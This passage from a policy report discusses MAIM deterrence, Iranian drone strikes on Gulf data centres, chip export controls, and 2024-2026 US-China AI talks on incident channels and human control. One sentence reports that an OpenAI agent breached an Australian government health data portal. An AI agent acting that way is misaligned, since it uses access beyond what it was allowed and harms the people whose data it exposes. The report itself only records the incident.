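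A state in the lead would give up the most by holding back. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could instead protect its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but think it may be no riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed red lines. However, the more a country hides and protects its work, the more its rival has to guess. MIRI suggests studying inducements, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI, which would give a state a reason to hold back beyond avoiding attack.

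### Attacks on data centres and talks between governments

Iranian drones damaged data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which supports the claim that such buildings are hard to defend. The attacks are much weaker evidence about MAIM's other premises. Iran was already at war and retaliating for strikes on its territory, so the attacks do not show whether one nuclear power would attack another's data centre in peacetime, or how the victim would respond.

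Governments have more often tried to slow a rival's AI by restricting its supplies. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200. Export controls don't require anyone to prove that a threshold has been crossed, and a government can reverse them. They also add to Chinese distrust. At the 2024 talks in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation quickly turned from the dangers of AI to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

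The two governments did reach one agreement that year, in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals.

The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). In late September the two presidents agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to create the channel for reporting AI incidents. The Greek technology publication InfoCom noted that the White House announcement did not include when the channel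 would start or what information each side would share.

Such a channel could reduce some false alarms. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it might have to deal with both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. If something similar happened to a Chinese data centre, a prompt American explanation might stop Beijing from treating an accident as sabotage. But a government that had carried out covert sabotage could offer the same explanation, so explanations sent through the channel would be less believable if both countries practised the lower steps of MAIM's ladder.

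The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out his aims for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in control.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what AI systems may be able to do. As officials described them, neither this understanding nor the September agreement includes a penalty for crossing a capability threshold.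 Bessent also said that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November and that preparations were again being handled through the trade negotiations. If the two governments exchange testing methods, they could at least learn whether they get the same result when testing the same model. They would need to know this before either could enforce a red line based on such tests.
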